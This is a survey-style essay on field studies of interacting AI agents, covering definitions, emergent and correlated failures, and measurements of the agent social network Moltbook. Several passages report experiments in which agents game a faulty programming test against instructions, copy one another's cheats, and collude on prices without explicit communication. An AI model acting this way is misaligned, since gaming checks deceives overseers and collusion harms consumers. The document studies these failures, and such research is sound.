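# Field Studies of AI Systems Interacting with Other AI Systems

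## What counts as a field study of interacting AI systems

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, over many steps, toward a goal. Most of the agents now in the news run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as running in a loop: the model plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a file store, observes the outcome, and plans again. They do not count a program as an agent if it sends a single prompt to a model and prints the reply, because it has no loop. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. A traveller who sends an agent to find a cheap flight is a principal, and so is the airline whose agent answers the enquiry.

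When two or more agents can affect what the others do or know, they form a multi-agent system. They can do this without exchanging messages, for example by reading and writing the same file. Running copies of a single design count as separate agents because each works from its own context, the text available to it at that moment.

How much anyone can control depends on who runs the agents. Within one company, a single organisation governs all the agents and can in principle stop any of them. Several companies may put their agents into a shared marketplace under agreed rules, and on the open internet agents may meet with no common authority over them. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Agents of different principals could still meet in shared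 documents, calendars and code, and consumers' agents had begun to act as customers of services that companies had built for people. These findings come from conversations with a selection of firms, so they are weak evidence about the open internet.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways interactions between agents can go wrong, based on the agents' goals and whether their cooperation is wanted. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. In conflict, agents whose goals differ but overlap reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without making the others worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as when agents that ought to compete on price keep prices high together. To illustrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one model on American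 driving conventions, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Much of the paper's evidence is similarly constructed. Of its thirteen case studies, ten are results from earlier research or the researchers' own experiments, and the other three are historical cases that don't involve language models. The researchers also recommend studying how well tests and simulations match real deployments.

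### Four questions

A field study here means a study of agents in use for someone's real purposes, in a setting that the researcher did not build for the study. Four questions help to classify a piece of work: whose agents are they, whose platform is it, whose interests are at stake, and who decides what changes?

Outsiders' agents have whatever models, instructions and careless settings their owners gave them, a mixture that a researcher assembling a sample would be unlikely to reproduce. A platform that someone runs for its own sake has rules and limits that nobody designed to make a hypothesis easy to test. Stakes matter because they determine who notices a failure and who bears the loss. A principal whose agent overspends will usually step in, and a field study should capture that correction. Whether the researcher decides what changes does not by itself determine if a study qualifies,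 because a researcher can alter something and still be in the field. It does affect what the results can show about causes and about how often things happen.

In a simulation, the researcher sets all the conditions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from 2023, in which researchers put 25 agents into an invented town and watched rumours spread and relationships form. Simulations can be very large and detailed. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) compares seven ways of organising a group of agents on 8,000 synthetic tasks, but states that this design does not substitute for field studies.

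A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models. The GovSim benchmark, which Hammond and colleagues describe, gives groups of agents a shared resource to manage, such as a lake full of fish. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models originally tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. But no one owned the fish, and no principal was there to change an agent's instructions when the catch fell.

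A live laboratory comes closer to ordinary use because its agents have real tools and run continuously, but researchers built the setting and outsiders have little to lose in it. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is harder to place because it can be done in any setting. Testers look for weaknesses by attacking a system in the ways most likely to make it fail. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the number of successes can't be used to estimate how often the same failure happens in ordinary use.

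### Four cases

Moltbook, a public social network only for AI agents, fits the definition. People other than the researchers run the agents, the site exists for purposes other than research, and a researcher who only reads the posts doesn't change what happens there. It is less clear how much the agents' owners have at stake, because many posts involve no loss to anyone.

A company's internal agent platform is a borderline case. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes one with over 100 agents, each with weeks of history and acting for a human principal. But the company had walled the platform off from other systems, and its own researchers supplied the attacks. The study would have counted as a field study if they had recorded ordinary work there, with real money and real appointments at risk.

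Studies whose agents run in the researchers' own virtual machines, which are computers that exist as software on a larger one, do not count as field studies. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave their agents real email accounts and let twenty researchers probe them for two weeks, but they call this setup a "live laboratory environment".

When investigators reconstruct an accident from logs, their work counts as a field study even though nobody planned one, because the agents, the platform and the losses all belonged to other people. An older example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes while automated programs traded. An incident among today's agents would also count. If the investigators then rerun the agents in a sandbox to see whether the failure recurs, that part of their work is a laboratory study.

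The word "field" in a title or a programme is a poor guide to whether the work is a field study. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "field testing" for one level of its AI testing programme, ARIA. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, the programme pairs people with AI applications in an environment that simulates real-world conditions. In the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven applications for three set scenarios, one of them a meal planner. By the four questions, this testing is laboratory work with human users.

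*Selling in the Wild* (2026) has the opposite problem. It is clearly a field study, but it was not designed to study AI systems interacting. From May to September 2026, it randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to a sales agent, another agent, or the site's usual chat service. The sales agent was there to serve people, but the trial could still have included some interaction between AI systems. Reid and colleagues warn companies that a service built for human customers becomes a multi-agent system as soon as a customer sends an agent.

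### Observation and experiment

The sales trial was both an experiment and a field study, a combination that writers on the subject do not always allow for. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) lists experiments, which can identify causes, alongside field studies and digital traces, which provide evidence of behaviour in natural settings. An earlier paper, *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), fits the trial better because it treats field interventions as distinct from both controlled experiments and observation.

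The economist List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, defines an experiment by who controls the assignment of the treatment rather than by where it takes place. If the researcher decides which units (people, agents or whole communities) get the treatment, normally at random, the study is an experiment, whether it happens in a university lab or on a trading floor. If the researcher doesn't control the assignment, they have to argue that the treated units would have resembled the untreated ones without the treatment. By this definition, a natural experiment counts as observation because the researcher doesn't assign the treatment. For example, a platform might change a rule for its own reasons, and a researcher might use the change to estimate an effect.

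Laboratory and field studies differ in other ways. List writes the gap between a laboratory estimate of an effect and the effect's size in the working market as a sum, Δₛ + Δₑ + Δₐ + Δₚ. The terms stand for the choice of subjects, the artificial environment, the subjects' awareness of the study, and the selection of those who agree to take part. The sum has no term for control of Zᵢ, because the researcher has that control in all the designs List compares. List wrote about people. When the subjects are agents, awareness could enter at two points instead of one, because an owner who hears of a study may rewrite the agent's instructions, and a model may also produce different output when its context looks like a test.

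Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of study, and one project can include more than one kind. *AIvilization v0* (2026), which studies a simulated society of agents, ran small controlled experiments on the agents' design, then opened its platform to the public in August 2025 and recorded what happened as users created and instructed their own agents. It bases its conclusions about the design on the experiments and uses the public run only for observations about that one society. The public run is itself a borderline case, because outsiders' agents ran on a platform that researchers built.

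*When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) is an observational field study of communities of agents that run on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. The agents have working roles outside the communities, and the researchers did not intervene. By contrast, Wilson and colleagues placed their own agents, with different personalities, models and guardrails, on a live platform full of agents that other people operated. Their study is a field experiment because it took place on a live platform, but it resembles a laboratory study in one respect, since the researchers measured the behaviour of agents they had set up themselves.

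| | Setting built by researchers | Setting in use for other people's purposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Observation** (the researcher assigns nothing) | The public run of *AIvilization v0*, near the border | *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*; natural experiments; accidents reconstructed from logs |
| **Experiment** (the researcher assigns the treatment) | The small controlled experiments of *AIvilization v0*; the driving test of Hammond and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues, with agents of their own; *Selling in the Wild*, with people on the other side |

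Field experiments are the hardest of these to arrange. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) graded seven ways of experimenting on social media with human users. They used nine properties, including realism and control, and graded each on a three-step scale by expert judgement. Simulations scored high on control and low on realism, while experiments through ordinary accounts on a closed platform scored high on realism and low on control. Experiments run by a platform's own staff do well on both, but they happen only when the company wants them. As far as the published comparison shows, nobody has repeated the exercise for platforms full of agents. Researchers there seem to face the same obstacle, since the platform's owner controls most of what they would need to change. Condom-Tibau and colleagues suggest avoiding it by using open platforms such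 as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and alter feeds or moderation services without the owner's cooperation.

Dedicated funding for research on interacting agents is recent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), dated 11 June, offered up to $10 million for work on the risks of large populations of agents deployed by many different actors, in grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes the subject as "a new area of research" in which the tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in group behaviour do not yet exist. The first of the call's four priority areas is sandboxes and testbeds, which count as laboratories here. The others are the science of agent networks, infrastructure for identity and reputation, and oversight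 of deployed agents. None is called field study, though oversight of deployed agents would be hard to develop without it. The Cooperative AI Foundation also observed that most current cases involve teams of agents under a single principal, which leaves field researchers few cases of agents with different principals to study.

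## Emergent effects and why tests of single systems miss them

Field researchers have few cases of agents with different principals to study, so they need a good reason to look for them. The usual reason is that groups of agents produce outcomes that tests of single agents would not predict. Checking this requires measuring what changes when agents interact.

Take any outcome Y, such as the number of times agents break a rule in a day's work. The interaction effect is

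interaction effect = E[Y | contact] − E[Y | no contact]

E is the expected value, the average over many repetitions, and both terms refer to the same agents doing the same tasks. The second term is the solo baseline. Some outcomes describe a group, such as whether at least ten agents fail on the same day. To get the baseline for these, the researcher runs each agent alone, on the inputs it would have had in the group, and then scores the separate runs together.

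It is hard to keep tasks the same when comparing agents that interact with agents that work separately. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the separate agents were not allowed to search. Within the core code, the two methods were about equally efficient per flaw. Most of the apparent benefit of interaction seems to have come from processing more text and searching more of the code.

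The measured size of an interaction effect also depends on the baseline. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with teams in which each agent served one user. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64% of the best achievable value, teams whose agents could message one another reached 30%, and teams without messages reached 7%. The gap between 64% and 30% is the loss from splitting the work among agents. The gap between 30% and 7% is the effect of messages, which is closer to an interaction effect, although even the silent agents drew on the same budget. In a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent patients into a full calendar, however, Opus 5 teams did worse with messages, succeeding in 69.5% of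 cases compared with 81.0% without them.

### Addition, correlation and influence

People use "emergence" to mean several things. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that nobody can compare or dispute such claims without a shared criterion. For safety research, it helps to distinguish addition, correlated failure and influence.

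Addition is the simplest group effect. If each of 1,000 agents sends a website ten unnecessary requests an hour, the site receives 10,000. That may bring the site down, but a researcher could have predicted the total by watching one agent and multiplying. To identify addition, a researcher checks whether the results of the solo runs sum to the group's total.

In correlated failure, many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, instructions or inputs, even if none has any information about the others. A researcher can detect it by running the agents separately and checking whether they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If the baseline scores these separate runs together, it already includes the correlated failures, so the interaction effect is zero unless contact adds something further. A researcher who tests one agent and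 assumes that the rest fail independently will see a large gap between forecast and outcome, and may wrongly attribute it to contact.

Influence means that one agent's output changes what another agent does. To identify it, a researcher compares agents that can see the others' output with agents that cannot, keeping everything else the same, including the wording of the instructions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) treats correlated failure ("monoculture collapse") and influence ("conformity bias") as separate failure modes. Using a second model may reduce correlated failure, whereas limiting influence means changing what agents see of one another.

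Riedl and Rosas propose a stricter test, taken from information theory. They split the information that the behaviour of two agents, X₁ and X₂, carries about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information can be obtained from either agent alone, while synergistic information requires observing both. Suppose two agents each pick left or right at random and collide whenever their picks differ. Knowing one pick doesn't help predict whether they collide, but knowing both is enough to tell, so all the information is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. Exact copies acting in step supply only redundant information, so a mass failure of copies is not emergent by this criterion, however much damage it does. The criterion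 is therefore more useful for classifying mechanisms than for ranking dangers.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) combines this decomposition with permutation tests, which scramble the data to break the connections between agents and recompute the score. If scrambling makes no difference, the agents were probably acting in parallel without coordinating. The test needs only a record of behaviour, so it might also work where nobody can rerun the agents.

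### How shared mistakes change the odds

Suppose that 100 agents each fail 1% of the time. On average one agent fails per trial, however their failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail together is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 100

If 100 agents each fail in 1% of trials and their failures are independent, the probability that ten or more fail together is about 0.00000008, or less than once in ten million trials. If the failures are fully correlated, all 100 agents fail together once in a hundred trials. A test of one agent would find the same 1% failure rate in both cases.

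Even partial correlation can matter. Suppose each of 100 agents fails in 1% of trials. A shared cause makes them all fail once in a thousand trials, and each agent's other failures are independent. Ten or more agents then fail together about once in a thousand trials, over ten thousand times as often as they would if all failures were independent.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave small open models questions with one right and one wrong answer. When the agents ran separately, with no connection between them, the errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. The researchers also had ten copies of one model trade in a simulated prediction market, where the price should combine the traders' knowledge. The copies were all right or all wrong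 far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. The market answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% that one copy achieved alone.

Anthropic describes similar behaviour in larger models. In an early version of an experiment on building a computer game, 30 agents running on the same model started work at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". The simultaneous start suggests that the agents produced the name separately, but Anthropic does not report a run with the agents kept apart, which would have ruled out copying. In a writing exercise with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". This is clearer evidence, because copying within a run could not explain why the title recurred across runs.

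A shared strategy for using a scarce resource may do harm, unlike a shared branch name. Anthropic also asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. Without another way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't say how typical this run was. It doesn't fit neatly under correlation or influence. The agents may each have adopted the strategy separately, but the crowding arose because they all used one system.

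Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, isolated this kind of loss. In the last round of their simulation, nine agents each had one job to finish and could send it to server A, which had room for six jobs, or server B, which had room for two. If m agents chose A and b chose B, the number of finished jobs was

C(m, b) = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

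so a group could finish eight at most. The agents received identical prompts, including a true record of a recent success at A, and could not see one another's choices. The design therefore excluded influence. In four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, and the groups finished about six jobs. Agents choosing independently, each with a 74% chance of picking A, would have finished 7.4 on average.

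Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. The nine members of a group saw either the same number or nine different ones. Across all the groups, both conditions used the same prompts, distributed differently. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, chose A 160 times out of 216 when their group shared a number and 158 times when the numbers differed. But groups that shared a number finished 5.12 jobs on average, while groups with different numbers finished 7.25. A test of single agents would have found practically no difference between the two conditions. The remedy did not work for agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5, which chose A whatever number they saw.

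### How agents change one another's behaviour

Anthropic's pricing experiments come closer to showing influence. They used a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. In theory, each seller undercuts the others until the price falls to cost. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in such games, gave them the same wholesale price and had each maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on explicit minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

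Anthropic reports no game in which the sellers could see neither messages nor listings, so it is hard to say how much of the matching came from watching competitors and how much from identical models arriving at the same price. Other evidence suggests that the result is not limited to Anthropic's set-up. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also saw simulated sellers drift into high prices without an explicit communication channel, and found that instructions not to collude were often not enough to prevent this.

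Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied influence more directly, in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and analysis fixed in advance. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and allowed an agent to stop and explain the problem. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

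Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams whose members could open a file of their teammates' submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions rather than to interaction between agents. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

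Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted files containing between zero and three accepted cheats. For gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, a single accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 44% to 96%. This 52-point rise is a better estimate of the interaction effect than the 87-point difference between the original solo rate of 7% and the 94% rate, because it excludes the effect of the acceptance sentence.

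Catching a cheat did not fully stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them a working method.

To study how cheating spreads in a larger group, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code carried a label. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid controlled only the planted agent's cheating, so some other shared cause could explain part of this difference. The control runs make that less likely, since only 2 of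 314 agents cheated in teams of 7 or 256 with an empty file. Some of the spread may not come from copying, though, because 14% of agents that saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated without having seen a cheat.

These results come from a narrow set of conditions. About 16,000 of the 20,111 agents ran on one model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Nobody yet knows how strongly cheating spreads in ordinary use. For one real group of agents, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* calls the strength of the spread "not yet clear".

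### The argument for going to the field

The argument for field studies begins with the premise that developers and researchers mostly test AI systems one at a time. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks. Nine had multi-agent risk as a main subject, and all nine ran in sandboxes with a restricted set of tools. The catalogue covers published benchmarks up to early 2026, so it provides little evidence about developers' internal tests, and several large multi-agent experiments have appeared since. The premise still holds for live settings, because none of the nine benchmarks tested groups of agents there.

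The next premise, that a group can lack a safety property all its members have, is logically certain. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves it for cases where a forbidden capability requires two others at once. For example, if one agent can read a secret file and another can send messages outside the company, neither can leak the file alone, but together they can. The proof shows that such failures are possible but does not estimate how often they happen.

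Experiments show that a group of AI agents can behave differently from its individual members. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word from two options. Repeated meetings could strengthen a model's initial preference, reverse it, or create one where there had been none. For one pair of words, Llama 3.1's preference reversed only in groups of six or more, so a test with two agents would have missed it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy groups of agents to test how they interact, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation.

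A laboratory can run the group tests that advice calls for, so the case for field studies needs a further premise, that laboratory groups lack the mix of models, owners and histories found in use. This is largely accurate. Flint and colleagues simulated only single-model groups, and the agents in Anthropic's experiments all ran on versions of Claude. There is also evidence that the mix matters. In the word game, with the options "her" and "his", two models settled on one word and two on the other, although their initial preferences were nearly identical. Owners' instructions can matter as much as the model. In the clinic of Paliskara and colleagues, three added instructions raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

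If these premises hold, laboratory tests can show that an interaction effect exists in a particular group of agents, but not how large it is among the agents people use. This does not imply that laboratory results are wrong or that effects are larger in the field.

One objection is that better laboratory tests would be enough, and for identifying causes this is largely right. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, point out that behavior in deployment has many causes at once, including platform features, timing and human intervention. Controlled experiments can change one of them at a time. Huang and colleagues did this for 15 kinds of group failure, changing only features of the interaction, such as who could talk to whom, while keeping the agents' roles and prompts fixed. An observer of deployed teams would have had little chance of tracing Vaid's first-round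 cheating to a single sentence.

But laboratory researchers can reproduce the mix found in use only if someone has already measured it. They also have to know which failures to look for, and some of those come from deployment, as with Anthropic's experiment on agents with conflicting instructions. The last of the five stages in Pierucci and colleagues' method is to compare the experiment with field data. They take a disagreement as a sign that the experiment left something out, its settings were wrong, or the field observation mixed up several causes.

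Another objection is that real populations are safer than laboratory ones because they are more varied. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to behave less uniformly than those in its experiments, because their contexts will differ and they will not all be Claude, but it still expects them to be much more alike than people in the same situation. Begin and colleagues found some evidence that variety helps. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of one model and 0.40 for pairs of different models.

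A correlation of 0.40 is still far from independence, and the models in that study were small. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' outputs correlate more with one another than with the truth, especially among larger models and those from the same company.

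Even when models fail independently, using a variety of them does not reduce every risk. Suppose the 100 agents in the earlier example run on ten models, ten agents to each, and that copies of a model always fail together while different models fail independently. The chance that all 100 agents fail at once is now negligible. But the chance that at least ten fail is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, compared with 1% when all of them run on the same model. Whether the varied population is safer depends on how many simultaneous failures it takes to cause harm. If it takes eleven, at least two models must fail together, and the chance of harm drops to about 0.4%.

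Variety can also cause miscoordination, as it did between the two driving models that Hammond and colleagues trained on different national conventions. A mix of models does not guarantee varied behaviour, either. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes the similarity agents start with from the similarity they adopt in response to incentives, so agents running on different models may still converge when they are rewarded for matching one another. A platform can also make agents act alike by giving them all the same instruction file or activating them at the same moment. Measuring how often a platform's agents act alike is therefore more informative than counting its models.

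## Measuring interaction from public records

Many platforms publish what their users post, so a researcher can study how agents interact without changing anything. In this kind of observational study, the researcher chooses a population of agents, collects records of what they did, turns the records into measures, and compares each measure with a baseline. The baseline is the hardest part. Nobody can rerun a whole social network with every agent kept apart to get a solo baseline, so observers have to use substitutes, such as shuffled data or a group of people. Their conclusions can depend on which one they pick.

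### Moltbook and its records

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened on 27 January 2026. Agents post in topical communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts, and vote them up or down. An agent's karma is a running total of the approval its posts and comments have received. The site doesn't verify whether a program or a person runs an account.

Researchers collect the data through the site's application programming interface (API), which lets programs request records directly. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, ran scripts against it for 61 days. The API accepted about 100 requests a minute and returned about 100 comments per request, so the longest threads came back incomplete. Ayan obtained 92.8% of the posts and 78.8% of the comments that the site reported. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, instead merged ten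 collections published by others, matching records by identifier. Only one of the ten covers the days after 11 February, so a gap in that source would look like a fall in activity.

Smaller datasets cover the site's first days and weeks. They include the ones used in *Agents in the Wild*, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), and a 10a Labs study of harmful posts, which the essay *No Agent's Land* reproduces.

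| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents in the Wild* | 9 days | 137,485 | 345,580 | 27,269 |
| Li, Li and Zhou | Launch to 8 February | 290,251 | 1,836,711 | 38,830 that posted |
| 10a Labs, in *No Agent's Land* | 28 January to 13 February | 228,684 | Not given | Over 39,500 |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 1,044,201 | 3,156,286 | 148,335 |
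| Ayan | 27 January to 29 March | 2,194,643 | 11,248,895 | 175,036 |

These datasets are not nested samples of one population. Ayan counted 371,221 posts on 9 February alone, more than 10a Labs collected over seventeen days that include that date, so the 10a Labs dataset must lack much of that day's activity. The number of agents is just as hard to determine. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* that the site had over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. The number of agents that posted or commented in Ayan's records is less than 7% of that figure.

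### Replies, reciprocity, influence and conflict

To study who responds to whom, Li, Ma and colleagues turned the comments into a network. A comment on a post adds an arrow from the commenter to the post's author, and a reply to a comment adds an arrow to the commenter. Reciprocity is then the share of arrows that have an arrow going back:

reciprocity = arrows with a return arrow ÷ all arrows

If four pairs of agents have had contact, and in only one pair each agent has commented on the other, there are five arrows from commenter to recipient. Two of them have a return arrow, so reciprocity is 40%. A researcher who counts pairs instead of arrows gets one in four, or 25%. When mutual commenting is rare, counting arrows gives almost twice the reciprocity that counting pairs does.

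Published estimates of reciprocity on Moltbook are mostly low. Ayan reports 2.69%, Feng and colleagues 2.9%, and *Agents in the Wild* 4.1%. Ayan contrasts his figure with the 19.7% that Holtz reported for the first three and a half days. A difference in definition could explain a factor of two at most. Missing comments also lower reciprocity, because an exchange looks one-way if either comment is missing. But with nearly four fifths of comments collected, this could hardly explain a sevenfold gap. The site's growth may explain more of it, because an agent can answer only so many others and automated accounts that comment on everything add many one-way links.

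Agents can respond to the content of a post even when reciprocity is low. Ayan compared the text of posts and comments using embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.182 for comments and the posts they answered, and 0.117 for posts and comments paired at random. Comments were therefore more relevant to their posts than chance would predict, but some of the difference may come from shared topics, since the random pairs mix communities and a comment in a philosophy submolt will resemble most philosophy posts. A stricter baseline would pair each comment with another post from the same community.

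Li, Li and Zhou looked for a more lasting influence. For each comment, they measured whether the agent's next 20 posts were more similar to the post it had commented on than its previous 20 were. They repeated the calculation with same-day posts that the agent had not commented on. In both cases the average change was about zero. This is compatible with Ayan's result, because an agent can write a relevant comment on a post and then continue posting as before.

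Conflict is harder to measure because researchers have to define it first. Feng and colleagues told a language model to label a text as conflict if it insulted or attacked someone, but not if it merely disagreed. Under posts with that label, 13.7% of comments also had it, compared with 3.6% under other posts. They call this contagion, but some topics attract both hostile posts and hostile comments, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the post from that of its topic or the kind of agent that reads it.

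### Do upvotes change what agents post?

Two of these studies seem to disagree about whether agents respond to votes. Feng and colleagues report that agents post more after a popular post and drift away from their personas, the self-descriptions on their profiles. Li, Li and Zhou report that votes have a negligible effect on what agents post next.

Feng and colleagues started from each agent's most upvoted post and calculated

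output shift ratio = posts after the top post ÷ all posts

They read a ratio above 0.5 as a sign that the agent posted more after its reward. Among some 45,000 agents with positive karma, the average ratio was about 0.6 for those with the most karma and about 0.35 for those in the middle of the ranking. They conclude that votes encourage posting, especially by popular agents.

The study gives no baseline for this ratio, but one is easy to work out. If votes had no effect, and the top post was equally likely to be any of an agent's n posts, the expected ratio would be

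(n − 1) ÷ 2n

That is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten, and close to 50% for one with hundreds. The median agent in Ayan's data posted three times. If agents with less karma also post less, as seems likely, much of the fall from 60% to 35% follows mathematically from their lower post counts.

Only the excess over 50% needs another explanation. Agents responding to votes could explain it, but so could timing. In Ayan's data, half of all comments had appeared by day 9 but half of all posts only by day 16, so early posts got more attention. If votes followed the same pattern, agents' top posts would tend to come early and most of their other posts would come later, whether or not any agent responded to votes. The ratio also doesn't account for time, so an agent could post less per day after its top post and still score above 0.5 if it stayed on the site long enough.

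To measure persona drift, Feng and colleagues took 9,214 agents with a self-description of at least 50 characters and three or more posts. They averaged the similarity between each agent's posts and its description, before and after the top post. The mean fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71.0% of the agents moved away from their descriptions. Again, they did not compare the top post with one chosen at random. They also find that similarity to the persona falls over an agent's first week, so some decline would probably follow any post.

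Li, Li and Zhou asked a narrower question, whether agents move towards the content that earned votes. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take ten consecutive posts by one agent and the ten that follow them.
2. In the first ten, find the three posts with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) and the three with the lowest.
3. Average the embeddings of the top three, the bottom three, the first ten and the next ten.
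4. Calculate how much the agent's distance from the top and bottom posts changed, where distance d is one minus the cosine similarity.
5. Shuffle the scores among the first ten posts and repeat the calculation.

The result of step 4 is called net progress:

Δ(top) = d(next, top) − d(current, top)

Δ(bottom) = d(next, bottom) − d(current, bottom)

net progress = Δ(bottom) − Δ(top)

Suppose an agent's distance from its popular posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25, while its distance from its unpopular ones rises from 0.30 to 0.32. Net progress is 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07, and the positive sign means the agent moved towards the posts that had earned votes.

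Step 5 is the permutation baseline. Shuffling breaks the link between posts and scores but leaves the posts and their order unchanged. If an agent changes its subject for an unrelated reason, the change affects the real and shuffled results alike. Li, Li and Zhou found that the two distributions almost coincided, both centred on zero. They got the same result when they compared word sequences instead of embeddings.

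The measurements are compatible. An agent could post more after a success, and move away from its self-description, without moving towards the subjects that had brought it votes. The interpretations conflict, because Feng and colleagues attribute the drift to rewards. Their figures show that drift occurred but not that votes caused it. A simple test of that claim would be to repeat their comparison around a randomly chosen post for each agent.

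The negative result is better supported, but it covers less than "negligible influence" suggests. An agent needs at least 20 posts to enter the calculation, which excludes most agents on the site. When posts have tied scores, the choice of the top and bottom three is partly arbitrary, which would dilute a real effect. Net progress also cannot detect a change in how often an agent posts.

### Which posts belong in the sample

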